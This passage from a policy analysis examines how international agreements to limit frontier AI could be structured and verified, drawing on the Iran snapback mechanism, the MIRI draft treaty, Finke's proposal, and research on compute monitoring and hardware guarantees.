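| 3 | Switches off a tenth of those chips under seal | Switches them back on |
| 4 | Seeks the other side's approval for large training runs | Resumes training without approval |

If B is not serious and never matches the first step, A loses only 0.5 points. A's expected result rises to 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, so beginning is worthwhile even though A trusts B no more than before. Even if A could not undo the steps, its expected result would be 0.7, so most of the improvement comes from dividing the risk. Taking turns to go first would reduce A's risk further.

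Reciprocal, step-by-step implementation works only if the steps are about equally risky. A state that intends to cheat might match three low-risk steps to reach a high-risk fourth, so its earlier compliance would be little evidence of its intentions. Some steps are also hard to reverse. A state can switch its chips back on within a day, but it cannot make the other state forget the location of a secret site. The first step should therefore cover only data centres that satellites can already see.

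The process also takes about eight months, in four steps of 60 days. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time.

### Penalties that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure, which diplomats call "snapback", for restoring sanctions even if a permanent member of the UN Security Council objected. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Restoring them would normally have required a new vote, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a country in the deal could instead notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent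 member could veto that vote, so one determined government could be enough to bring the sanctions back.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The three governments had little time left to act, because the right to use snapback expired on 18 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

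The UN sanctions on Iran came back, but the committee that supervises them has not functioned since. Russia and China consider the snapback invalid and have blocked the committee, which did not meet in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee has no chair and that the two countries rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate.

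Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and governments that agree can enforce them at home. At the UN, however, much of the regime is in force but not implemented. Resolution 2231 removed the veto over the return of the sanctions but not over the appointment of the people who would monitor them. A better clause would restore the chair, the experts and their budget along with the sanctions.

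Snapback also did little to hold the deal together. It covered Iran's violations, so the United States faced no penalty for leaving in 2018. The United States still argued, in a letter published by the United Nations (2020), that it could use the mechanism. Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium grew to more than 440 kilograms, according to the figure France gave the Council. A limit on AI would need a penalty that worked against either superpower, even one that had left the agreement.

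### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for a limit on AI development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

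The main limits depend on the number of computing operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned, with similar exceptions |

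The ban would start at a hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, low enough that it would have covered some models developers had already trained by 2025. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because they can improve a model without more computing power.

Governments would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring at a declared site within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would have affected very few hobbyists. Anyone who hid a cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a banned training run. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, but the operator of a site would have to switch its chips off if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing.

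This last rule is the draft's best protection against an empty agreement, because it gives anyone who wants to use their chips a reason to help the inspectors. Similarly, training runs that need approval cannot start if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree. However, the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

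The Council's penalties would also require consensus. But another article lets any member act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That member could begin with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres. The other members would promise not to treat justified action as aggression. As Baruch's critics noted, great powers could do this anyway. Stating the threat openly may deter cheating, but it may also deter governments from signing. A mistaken accusation between nuclear powers could also start a war.

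The MIRI draft also mentions a less violent penalty that would take effect by default, without a committee having to meet to impose it. Chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. However, this would let each superpower shut down the other's data centres, and the draft's main text does not require the mechanism.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is weakest on how it would begin. Several deadlines run from entry into force, but no article specifies which ratifications that requires. The technical body in charge of monitoring would not exist until the coalition did, so it would have to hire its staff and oversee the registration of the world's AI chips in the same 120 days. Scher and colleagues do, however, urge governments to start tracking chips and funding verification research beforehand.

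Scher and colleagues also sketch a path of six stages. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese presidents. The second stage adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and the third brings negotiations on limits and trials of verification. The full agreement follows, and governments then use the pause to solve the safety problems and eventually build superintelligence safely. The US–China incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Nothing obliges the two governments to move from one stage to the next, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

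Some of the draft's assumptions are also out of date. It is fairly lenient about the use of existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could contribute much to building superintelligence. OpenAI's agents now complete many of the company's shorter research tasks, so an agreement signed now might have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them, which is harder.

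### How a state gets out

Governments hesitate to join a limit they cannot leave, but they gain little security if a rival can leave it overnight. The limits in the Iran nuclear deal were set to expire in stages from 2020 to 2031, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank critical of the deal. The expiry dates made the limits easier for Iran to accept. American opponents used the dates as one of their main arguments against the deal, and President Trump repeated that argument when he withdrew.

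The MIRI draft agreement makes leaving difficult. It has no expiry date, and a departing state must give 12 months' notice. During that time, the state must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. Other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A government with any doubts about the danger would probably refuse to sign.

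Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for terms that more governments could accept. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used to train AI, with a few less capable countries outside the agreement. States might leave because the agreement had achieved its purpose or because they wanted to withdraw early. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey specifies what achievement would end it. Most deal with early withdrawal, often by letting a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments do not recognise that withdrawal as valid.

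Finke's agreement would last five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

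An agreement that expires after a few years and has an adjustable cap should make governments more willing to join. A government that doubts the danger would risk a few years of restraint instead of decades, and one that accepts the danger could expect the cap to rise as safety work succeeded. A new government that disliked the agreement could also wait for it to expire, which would do less damage than ignoring it.

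The most reluctant party gains leverage as the fifth year approaches, because it could end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and extension. Companies that expected this could spend the final year preparing to train much larger models, a problem Finke acknowledges. The treaty could instead keep the cap in place until the parties agreed to raise it, but reluctant governments would then be less likely to sign.

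Like Article 43 of the UN Charter, Finke's plan postpones a difficult question, but the cap would already be in force while governments argued about how to lift it.

### What inspectors could check

Verification methods are most advanced for finding and counting chips. Intelligence agencies can locate very large data centres from their buildings, heat and power lines. According to the MIRI draft's commentary, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. The difficulty is uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips, and sites with fewer than 100 are expected to be hard to find. Once a site is declared, inspectors can count its chips and install cameras using existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that such visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

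Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. Three rely on people: whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments could start these with little preparation, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure signals such as power use. All three need substantial research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat.

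Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computation power readings would fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, and a schedule designed to disguise its energy use could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If these results carried over to a data centre with 10,000 chips, a cheat could hide the work of 4,100 chips with the disguised schedule, or 590 under the strictest conditions.

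*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cruder method that may be ready sooner, which is to slow the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but they need to exchange very little to answer questions in text. Each group could therefore still run existing models but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, though better methods of distributed training could make it less effective.

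According to the MIRI draft's commentary, stronger devices, chips that can report securely on their own use, are expected to take two to five years to develop. Rival governments would also have to trust whoever made them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting each chip with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if the processors disagree. Inspectors could also test a random sample from the factory. If they tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100.

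Verification methods still have gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would help inspectors check declared work but could not reveal undeclared chips elsewhere. Inspectors also have no dependable way to verify a ban on research, since a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new algorithm. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher describes this as one of the plan's weak points.

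Governments have often refused inspections that were technically possible, so technical feasibility is not enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

### Building verification before agreeing limits

Governments could develop and test inspection methods before negotiating limits. They would know what an inspection revealed before promising to accept it, and could choose a limit that both militaries would allow inspectors to check. Leaders would have less opportunity to announce a principle and leave the inspections to a committee. The SALT talks benefited in this way from satellites that were already in use. A trial would also require little political commitment, since each government could offer one data centre for inspection without restricting anyone.

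Governments could use trials of verification methods as an excuse to delay limits on AI. No method will be perfect, so an opponent of limits can always ask for one more trial. American officials objected to the Biological Weapons Convention's protocol on similar grounds. A research programme of this kind could end up serving the same purpose as Dimitrov's empty institutions.

Delay would also make verification harder. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection, and eventually it would have to be low enough to cover ordinary computers.

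This argument is strong against waiting for complete verification but weak against starting the work early. Governments could first limit the number of chips in large data centres, because inspectors can already count them, and add limits on training as verification methods improved. They could also set a date for a provisional training cap to take effect unless both sides agreed to postpone it. If the trials succeeded and a government still asked for a postponement, verification was probably not its real objection.
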